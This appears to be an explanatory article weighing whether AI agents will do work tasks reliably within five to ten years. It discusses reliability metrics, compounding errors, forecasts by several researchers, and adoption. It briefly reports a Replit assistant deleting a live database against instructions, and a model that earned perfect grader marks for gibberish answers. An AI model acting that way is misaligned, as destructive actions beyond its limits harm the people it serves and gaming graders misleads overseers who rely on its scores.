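# Will AI do work tasks reliably within five to ten years, or is that a decade or more away?

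## What counts as doing a work task reliably

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now complete some computer-based work that used to need a trained person, such as fixing bugs in programs, searching the web and writing up the findings, and changing customers' bookings. They also make mistakes often enough that someone usually has to watch or check them. Researchers, economists and companies disagree about when that will change. Some expect AI to do most computer-based work dependably within five to ten years, while others expect this to take a decade or more. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because the wording is loose, since people may say a system "can do" a task when it only sometimes succeeds and no firm would let it work unsupervised.

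### Agents and scaffolds

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code interpreter. The *scaffold* (some companies say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory, checks its work and lets it try again.

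The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue on agents in early 2026, describes the loop that nearly all agents follow. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing rules and the history so far. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The scaffold runs any requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The prompt grows with every round and a model can take in only so much text, so scaffolds compress older material, which sometimes loses a detail that matters later. A new session also starts with no memory of the last one, so some scaffolds have the agent write progress notes into files for the next session to read.

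The same model can therefore be more or less dependable in different products. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that any test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance and the model fills in the pieces, from agents, in which the model chooses the steps as it goes. Workflows are more predictable, but they suit only tasks whose steps someone can lay out beforehand, which excludes a good deal of office work.

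### Doing a task once and doing it unsupervised

One correct result shows that a system can do a task, but before leaving it to work alone, a firm needs to know how often it will fail over the next few hundred attempts and what happens when it does. *Reliable task completion* means finishing a kind of task correctly often enough, and with failures mild or detectable enough, that nobody needs to redo the work or supervise it closely. "Correctly" refers to the actual result, not the agent's account of it. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, Anthropic counts the task as done only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

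Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous. They look for four properties:

- consistency: the agent gives the same result when it runs again under the same conditions;
- robustness: performance holds up when a user rephrases the request, a data format changes or a tool breaks down;
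- predictability: the agent's stated confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right;
- safety: the damage stays limited when it fails.

Their example of inconsistency is an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. They also compare two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One succeeds on the same tasks every time, so a firm can give it those tasks and leave the rest to staff. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so the firm can't safely give it any of them.

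One objection is that a sufficiently capable system will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, which is trivially consistent. They reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as the agents improve. That is a sound reply for present systems, but much of the dispute depends on how quickly reliability improves as capability rises, which the reply does not settle. Over 24 months, they measured only small gains in reliability.

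### How small error rates add up

Many tasks succeed only if every step is done correctly. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. To arrange a meeting, an agent may have to find the right participants, look for a free slot, reserve a room and update everyone's calendar. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and gives no partial credit. The correct solution changes about 25 database entries on average and 221 in the largest task.

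If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and errors in different steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% success per step, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
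|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

People who doubt that agents will soon work unsupervised often use this calculation, but it omits agents' ability to notice and fix their errors. Anthropic describes agents as using results from their surroundings at every step, such as the output of a program, to judge their progress. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps but catches and corrects four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps then end in a lasting error, and the chance of completing 20 steps without one rises from 36% to 82%. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error, the agent would have to catch and correct about 99.8% of its mistakes.

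Agents can catch more of their mistakes in some kinds of work than in others. When code fails a test, the agent sees the failure and can try again, but it gets no error message if it misreads a clause in a contract. Some mistakes are also discovered too late, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, a case cited by Rabanser and colleagues. Errors also aren't independent, since a wrong assumption near the start can spoil every later step, even those the agent carries out properly. Multiplying the success rates of the steps shows why long tasks are risky, but it doesn't reliably predict how an agent will do on a particular one.

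### Once in several tries, or every time

Two measures with similar names distinguish an agent that can succeed from one that succeeds dependably. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. With ten attempts, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is below 6%.

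Pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who built τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and must follow company rules. The measure is useful in customer service, where many people bring the same request and each expects correct treatment. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail part of the test its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

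Newer systems still show a gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest in Zheng and colleagues' main setting, succeeding in 74% of attempts. It solved 88% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 59% of them all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been 98% and 40%. The actual figures are closer together because the model almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost never at others. That is better for a firm than the average suggests, provided the firm can tell which tasks are which.

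The software engineer Marc Brooker (2026) objects to pass@k as a general measure because it is "exponentially forgiving", so nearly anything looks good with enough attempts. A person who tries an agent ten times and gets one usable result will regard it as broken. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no human waiting. In those cases the scaffold can discard failed attempts and keep one that passes, so a high pass@k leads to a dependable result with some extra computing. Without such a check, someone has to search the attempts for a good one.

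### How often is often enough

How accurate an agent must be to count as reliable depends on how it is used. An agent that drafts customer replies for an employee to read before sending may save time even if one draft in ten is wrong, as long as reading a draft takes less time than writing one. The employee can correct or rewrite the bad drafts. If the same agent paid refunds immediately, without review, a firm with 1,000 requests a day would make 100 wrong decisions a day at that error rate, and ten at 99% accuracy. Some would be overpayments that the firm may never recover, and others would leave customers without money they are owed.

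Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish between output that a person reviews and output that takes effect directly. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite imperfect reliability because a reviewer can catch their errors. Without review, every error becomes a real failure, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Refunds are a realistic example, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation when they ran τ-bench. As an example of a much stricter standard, they note that the American aviation regulator works with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

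Firms can also tolerate more errors if they limit the harm each one can do. In a sample test for a customer support agent, Anthropic requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and to refund no more than 100 dollars. With a cap like that, and a human to handle larger claims, a firm can accept an error rate that would otherwise be reckless. Human staff make mistakes too, so for most office work it makes more sense to compare AI with the people who do the work now than with perfection.

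### Three questions and three views

People who argue about AI and work often mix up three questions:

1. When can an AI system do the task at all?
2. When does it do the task dependably?
3. When do firms hand the task over?

A single fair test can show whether an AI is able to do a task. Showing that it is dependable takes many attempts under varied conditions and a record of how the failures turned out. Whether people hand the task over also depends on cost, law, customers, habit and who answers for mistakes. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport discusses a newspaper article in which the educator Sal Khan predicted large job losses, partly because someone had told him that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the workers in a call centre. That claim is about ability, and it neither includes an error rate nor shows that the call centre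 will let anyone go. Organisations can also hand over a task too early, as when New York City's official chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law, another of the failures that Rabanser and colleagues list.

The debate has three main positions. The *fast view* is that AI will do most computer-based work tasks reliably within five to ten years. The *technical slow view* is that present methods lack something reliable work needs, and that developing it will take a decade or more. The *slow-adoption view* is that AI will keep getting more capable, but its dependable use at work will spread over decades. Someone can hold both the fast view and the slow-adoption view, expecting dependable agents by the early 2030s but expecting most firms to take much longer to reorganise around them.

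In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil sorts well-known participants by how large and rapid an effect on jobs they expect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek are on the rapid side, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are on the slower side. Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote the Princeton work on reliability, so they have contributed both a leading argument for slow adoption and one of the main ways to measure reliability.

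Few people on any side predict that progress will stop completely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes fairly close when he tells Newport that large language models will never deliver what companies promise of agents, but that doesn't rule out other technologies.

### The "year of agents"

The dispute took its present form after a forecast that, as most people understood it, turned out wrong. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce, as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. His colleague Kevin Weil spoke of agents that would fill in paperwork and book hotel rooms, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce announced a "digital labor revolution". Agents were already good at programming, but Newport found that nothing comparable arrived for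 other work. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of overprediction in the industry and suggested speaking of a "Decade of the Agent". The Decoder judged the same year a quiet success, because ordinary models had become able to plan and use tools without most users noticing. The two verdicts are compatible, because Newport was asking whether agents had taken over work, while The Decoder was assessing what the models had become able to do.

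Expectations for 2026 were mixed. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) warned of more "messy agent rollouts" and quoted an executive at the messaging company Slack who expected most company agents to sit idle. The models then improved quickly during the year, especially in the length of the tasks they could finish, and the drop-down menu became a much weaker argument. But when Newport asked small businesses how they used AI, in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?*, he found them building quick, rough software tools to simplify parts of their operations. They had kept their staff rather than hand whole jobs over to AI.

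## The case that AI will work reliably within five to ten years

People who expect AI to work reliably within five to ten years argue mainly from how quickly AI systems are improving, and much less from how firms use them today. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* accepts that the wider economy is only starting to adopt current models. It argues that models will soon be far more capable, partly because AI is doing more and more of the work of improving them.

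### Who holds the view

In November 2026, Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The group is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research. Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

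OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman called this an internal goal and said the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By November 2026, OpenAI was claiming "strong progress" towards this goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

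Two other prominent supporters of this view are Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Both responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own figures and thought near-full automation of its research was plausible by the end of 2027.

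Others close to this group are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But nearly all these forecasts go further than the claim that AI will do office work reliably within five to ten years, which could be right even if most of them are wrong.

### The argument in five premises

Taken together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

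1. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially for years and is still growing.
2. Companies have committed the money that drives this growth, and rising revenue will pay for more.
3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding attempts that succeed, also teaches planning and recovery from errors. Companies use it on *checkable tasks*, such as code that must pass tests, but the habits carry over to other work.
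4. Scaffolds make up for weaknesses in the models by adding checks, memory and parallel attempts.
5. AI that does AI research will help to find whatever is still missing.

The conclusion is that AI will do most computer-based work tasks reliably within five to ten years. All five premises could be true of systems that only occasionally do impressive things, so each premise needs a further reason to think it would make failures rarer.

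### From longer tasks to fewer failures

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for a model from March 2024 and 12 hours for one from early 2026. No firm would accept a 50% failure rate, but Anthropic says the trend looks the same at a required success rate of 80%.

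A system that completes long tasks half the time should complete shorter ones much more often. The simplest model for calculating how often, the *constant failure rate model*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If the time horizon is *H* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*H*.

| 50% time horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Success on an eight-hour task |
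|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 94% | 63% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% | 95% |
| 550 hours | 99.9% | 99% |

Going from 12 hours to 550 hours takes about five and a half doublings. At the recent rate Anthropic gives, one doubling every four months, that would take a little under two years. By this reasoning, AI will become reliable at short tasks first and then at longer ones.

The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly, but real agents fail on some short tasks every time. It also starts from a measurement on software tasks, and other work may be harder for AI. The AI Futures Project has itself grown wary of relying on time horizons. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

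Spending can make AI more reliable by paying for larger training runs and for more computing power per task, which lets an agent check its work or try again. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue from better models pays for the computing power to build the next ones. This is a reason to expect spending to continue, but only while customers find the products worth paying for.

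### How Cotra came to expect more

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) says a prediction she made on 14 January was too low, even though she had expected fast progress. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her central guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

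Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the number literally. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But with ten more months of progress ahead, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would fail at half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

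The results on individual tasks also impressed her. METR's test set included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Given very exact specifications, agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that turns code into a form computers can run), projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

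However, Opus 4.6 solved only four of the 19 tasks reliably. Cotra's evidence therefore shows a large increase in what agents can sometimes do, but a much smaller set of long tasks that people could leave to them. It supports the fast view only if one expects the other ten tasks to become reliable too as models improve.

Other people changed their minds just as quickly. Wiblin (2026), also of 80,000 Hours, recalls that Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". After METR's November report, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. These changes show that the evidence surprised well-informed people, but forecasts that move by years within months are not very stable.

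### What training and scaffolds add

Of the five premises, the one about reinforcement learning is most directly linked to reliability. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. If the model solves a task in one attempt out of four at first, training pushes it towards solving that task every time. When pass@k is high, training has successful attempts to reward, and pass^k then rises.

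Models often succeed at long tasks by making a plan, noticing when a step has failed and trying something else. Rewarding these successes in training strengthens those habits as well as the final answer. The case for reliable AI within five to ten years depends on the habits carrying over to *messy tasks*, which have unclear goals, other people involved, slow feedback or no agreed test of success.

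Anthropic does not make that claim outright, but some of its results are what one would expect if it were true. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave it in programming sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do what Anthropic says would normally be two to three days of work.

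This supports the idea that agents can plan and recover when a task is poorly specified. It is weaker evidence about office work in general, because a coding agent can test its work by running it. Also, the success ratings came from another Claude model, which judged about one in four sessions unsuccessful.

Scaffolds can reduce failures even if the model stays the same. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. People or other checks would still have had to find the rest.

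Cotra thinks scaffolds might also let agents take on very long projects. A month's work can be divided fairly well among several people, unlike an hour of debugging, where each step depends on the one before. She suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. Manager agents would assign the tasks, worker agents would complete them, and all of them would rely on written records, so no single agent would have to remember the whole project. Agents are cheap enough to run, and patient enough, to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

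She doubts this will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture, and dividing six months of work into pieces that workers can do without that understanding might take two months. Each piece also has to be done reliably, because small error rates add up across pieces just as they do across steps.

### AI research as a way round the gaps

Even if today's methods lack something, such as a way to learn from experience, people who expect reliable AI within five to ten years argue that this is a research problem and that AI is making research faster. Better models would help researchers solve the problem sooner, and the resulting models would speed up research again.

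Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from the routine work of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from sudden insight. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000 in computing costs. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

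Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had models suggest the next step. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if Claude never acquired this judgement, because people could set the direction and leave the rest to Claude.

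METR's report strengthened this premise, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions. According to his summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on those tasks need not mean equally fast progress on messy work, where it is harder for researchers to measure whether a change has helped.

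### Which premises the conclusion needs

This conclusion requires models to keep improving, though not necessarily as fast as they are now. It also requires the gains to extend to work that no program can score. If AI became dependable only at programming and mathematics, it would still be far from doing most computer-based work reliably.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may be enough to spread the gains that far. If it is, AI-run research only brings the date forward. If it isn't, the argument relies on AI-run research to find another method in time. Faster spending and better scaffolds mostly affect the date, as long as companies keep paying for enough computing power to improve their models.

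Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can produce the judgement to choose good problems. It also thinks the trend could stall for lack of a new idea or a shortage of chips and electricity, but considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, and "we have not yet seen that curve bend". That is a fair reason to expect more progress on the abilities Anthropic measures. Wiblin reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and found it less decisive than it looks, counting the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting.

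### If progress slows markedly

A more moderate version of the fast view does not depend on AI research continuing to accelerate. Suppose the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles only once a year, a third of the recent rate. Under the constant failure rate model, agents would still reach 99% success on eight-hour software tasks in the second half of 2031 and 99.9% around the end of 2034.

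The AI Futures Project's own slower forecasts gave similar dates. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026), an earlier version of the group's forecasting model put largely autonomous programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, after accounting for electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and limited chip supply.

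This version is easier to defend because it allows for a large error in the estimated speed of progress. It still assumes that agents will become dependable at messy work as well as at software. If they keep failing at the same kinds of messy tasks, a longer time horizon on software tasks won't make them reliable at most office work by 2036.

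## The case that reliable AI work is a decade or more away

People who expect a longer wait make two separate arguments. The technical argument is that AI still lacks some of the abilities it needs, and the adoption argument is that firms reorganise slowly. The technical argument weakened in 2026, when two of its best-known advocates, Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revised what they had said a year earlier.

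### Karpathy's decade of agents

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked Karpathy in October 2025 what would take ten years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) "Actually making it work," Karpathy answered. He thinks of an agent as an employee or intern, and he gave several reasons why nobody would hire one yet:

- it isn't intelligent enough;
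- it is too weak at handling images and other material besides text;
- it can't properly operate a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse;
- it lacks *continual learning*, the ability to keep what it learns in one piece of work and use it in the next.

Karpathy had just spent about a month writing nanochat, a roughly 8,000-line program that builds a simple version of ChatGPT from scratch, and agents had been little help. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept suggesting the standard one. They did well on code that appears often on the internet but badly on code that nobody had written before. AI researchers need a lot of new code, so he expected AI to speed up their work less than people who predict faster progress assume.

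Karpathy also thinks reinforcement learning is a crude way to teach. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and three attempts reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns before the solution. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single mark at the end. Marking each step would provide more information, but it is hard to automate. If developers use a second language model as the marker, training tends to produce answers that the marker wrongly rates as correct. In one case, a model earned perfect marks for solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

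Karpathy's estimate of ten years rests mainly on intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail. The remaining problems seem to him tractable but difficult. He once worked at OpenAI on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before capable language models existed to build them on. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agents had little to learn from. He thinks people have repeatedly tried to build complete agents before the parts were ready, and that training methods need perhaps three to five more major improvements.

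Within three months, Karpathy had changed his mind about programming. The Decoder reported that he had concluded coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, and that he was leaving most of his own coding to them. In a February post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes one of his examples, in which an agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have been a weekend's work three months earlier.

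By October 2026 he thought AI could do some technical work in weeks that might have taken leading experts years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He added that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, and that people were struggling to review what thousands of agents produced together. His view of programming had changed a lot, which shows how far off a forecast based on intuition can be. The problem of learning remains, because an agent can work for hours on one task and still begin the next with only its notes.

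### Patel on workers who cannot learn

Patel focused on that problem in a June essay on his site, the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up interview transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and involve only text. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing what worked with his audience. The models did not improve, so he still hired people.

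Patel argues that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for what they learn through practice, such as knowledge of the firm, an understanding of their own mistakes and many small improvements. A system that can't learn this way, he says, can do many of an employee's tasks but can't replace the employee. He compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes. Models adapt within a session, but much of what they learn is lost when it ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

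Patel thought that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Both dates fall within the fast view's ten years, but his outlook was slow because AI might miss them. He expected the rapid growth in computing power used for training to end around 2030, after which each year would be much less likely to bring the breakthrough. In December 2025, he estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

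Patel also explained why more training on checkable tasks might not solve the problem, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Agents had improved much more slowly at ordering items from websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether they ordered the right item. He thinks a major reason is that models need enormous numbers of attempts to learn anything. Developers can run a thousand identical copies of a programming task, but an online shop would detect and block a thousand agents repeating the same purchase. Developers can get round this by building copies of websites, but they can't copy a court case, an election or a new business, where the result may take months and nobody can go back and change one decision to see what difference it made.

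Others disputed how serious the obstacle was. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that people may learn at work through something much like reinforcement learning, noticing whether a job went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but that both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, who said continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas, who expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the problem was hard but expected AI-run research to solve it years before 2032.

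Patel has since adopted much the same argument as Kokotajlo. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026, by his account, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies need methods that measurably improve their models, not new theory for its own sake, and that a patient search through known ideas can find many such methods.

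Patel still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He therefore keeps his premise about learning on the job and drops only the assumption that researchers would need many years to solve the problem. His new forecast depends on AI research having good measures of success. One critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game. Patel suggests several, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. A high score would be evidence of faster learning in general, though less direct evidence than six months of improvement in a real job.

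### Marcus and LeCun on language models

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun make a stronger claim, that language models are the wrong foundation for human-like intelligence, however much companies train them. Marcus told Newport that companies that built agents on these models were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". He argues that the models are unreliable because they learn patterns in text, so they do well on cases that resemble their training material and badly on unfamiliar ones. They also have no separate store of facts and rules to check an answer against, and they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. More training can make errors rarer, but it can't guarantee a correct answer.

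Marcus proposes combining neural networks with explicit rules, databases and logic, which makes his prediction harder to test than it sounds. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he cited models that use a code interpreter as evidence for this approach. Most coding agents now use such tools. If those agents become dependable, Marcus can credit the tools, but the distinction won't matter to employers. For office work, the important part of his claim is that agents will stay unreliable wherever no tool can check the model's output. In programming, where tools can check a good deal, the improvement Karpathy reported is evidence against the idea that agents will never deliver what companies promised.

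LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has two main arguments. The first applies the calculation about small error rates to tokens, the small pieces of text that make up a language model's answer. If each token has some chance of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. Like the version for the steps of a task, this leaves out the possibility that the model corrects its errors. In 2025, Patel was already impressed by models that abandoned an unproductive line of reasoning and tried another.

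LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information about how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems with a world model, a component that predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can choose among them. The world model would predict only the important features of what happens next. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

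This argument is more persuasive for robots than for office work, much of which consists of text, numbers and software. It also supports the technical case for a long timeline only if the alternative to the current approach is slow to mature. In 2024 LeCun said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, so he objects more to the current approach than to the timing.

### AI as normal technology

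Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't need language models to fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that this will take decades. They distinguish three things that progress at different speeds:

- methods, such as a new kind of model or a new way to train it;
- products, which apply a method to a particular job;
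- adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work in order to use the products.

A new method can spread among researchers within months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer. Developers discover many failures only when people use the product, and where mistakes are dangerous, they can expand that use only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after a doctor had suspected the infection. They make a similar point about law, where a high score on the bar exam is weak evidence of being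 able to do a job that doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

Even once an AI product is dependable, organizations may need years to use it well. When electric motors replaced steam engines, factories gained little until their owners rearranged the machines, the buildings and the work, which took decades. The argument rests on the premise that people and institutions limit the pace of change, however good the technology becomes.

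The comparison with factories fits less well for AI that could join a team, ask questions and learn the job. A firm doesn't have to redesign its building to hire a remote employee, and it might not need to reorganise much for such an AI either. Patel expects AI that learns in this way to spread rapidly through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of the point. Late in 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also expected models to reach the top scores on most existing tests before long.

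Their main contribution to the debate in 2026 was the Princeton reliability study, which found only small gains. If reliability keeps improving that slowly, firms will have good technical reasons to wait, as well as the organisational ones.

### Erdil's twenty years

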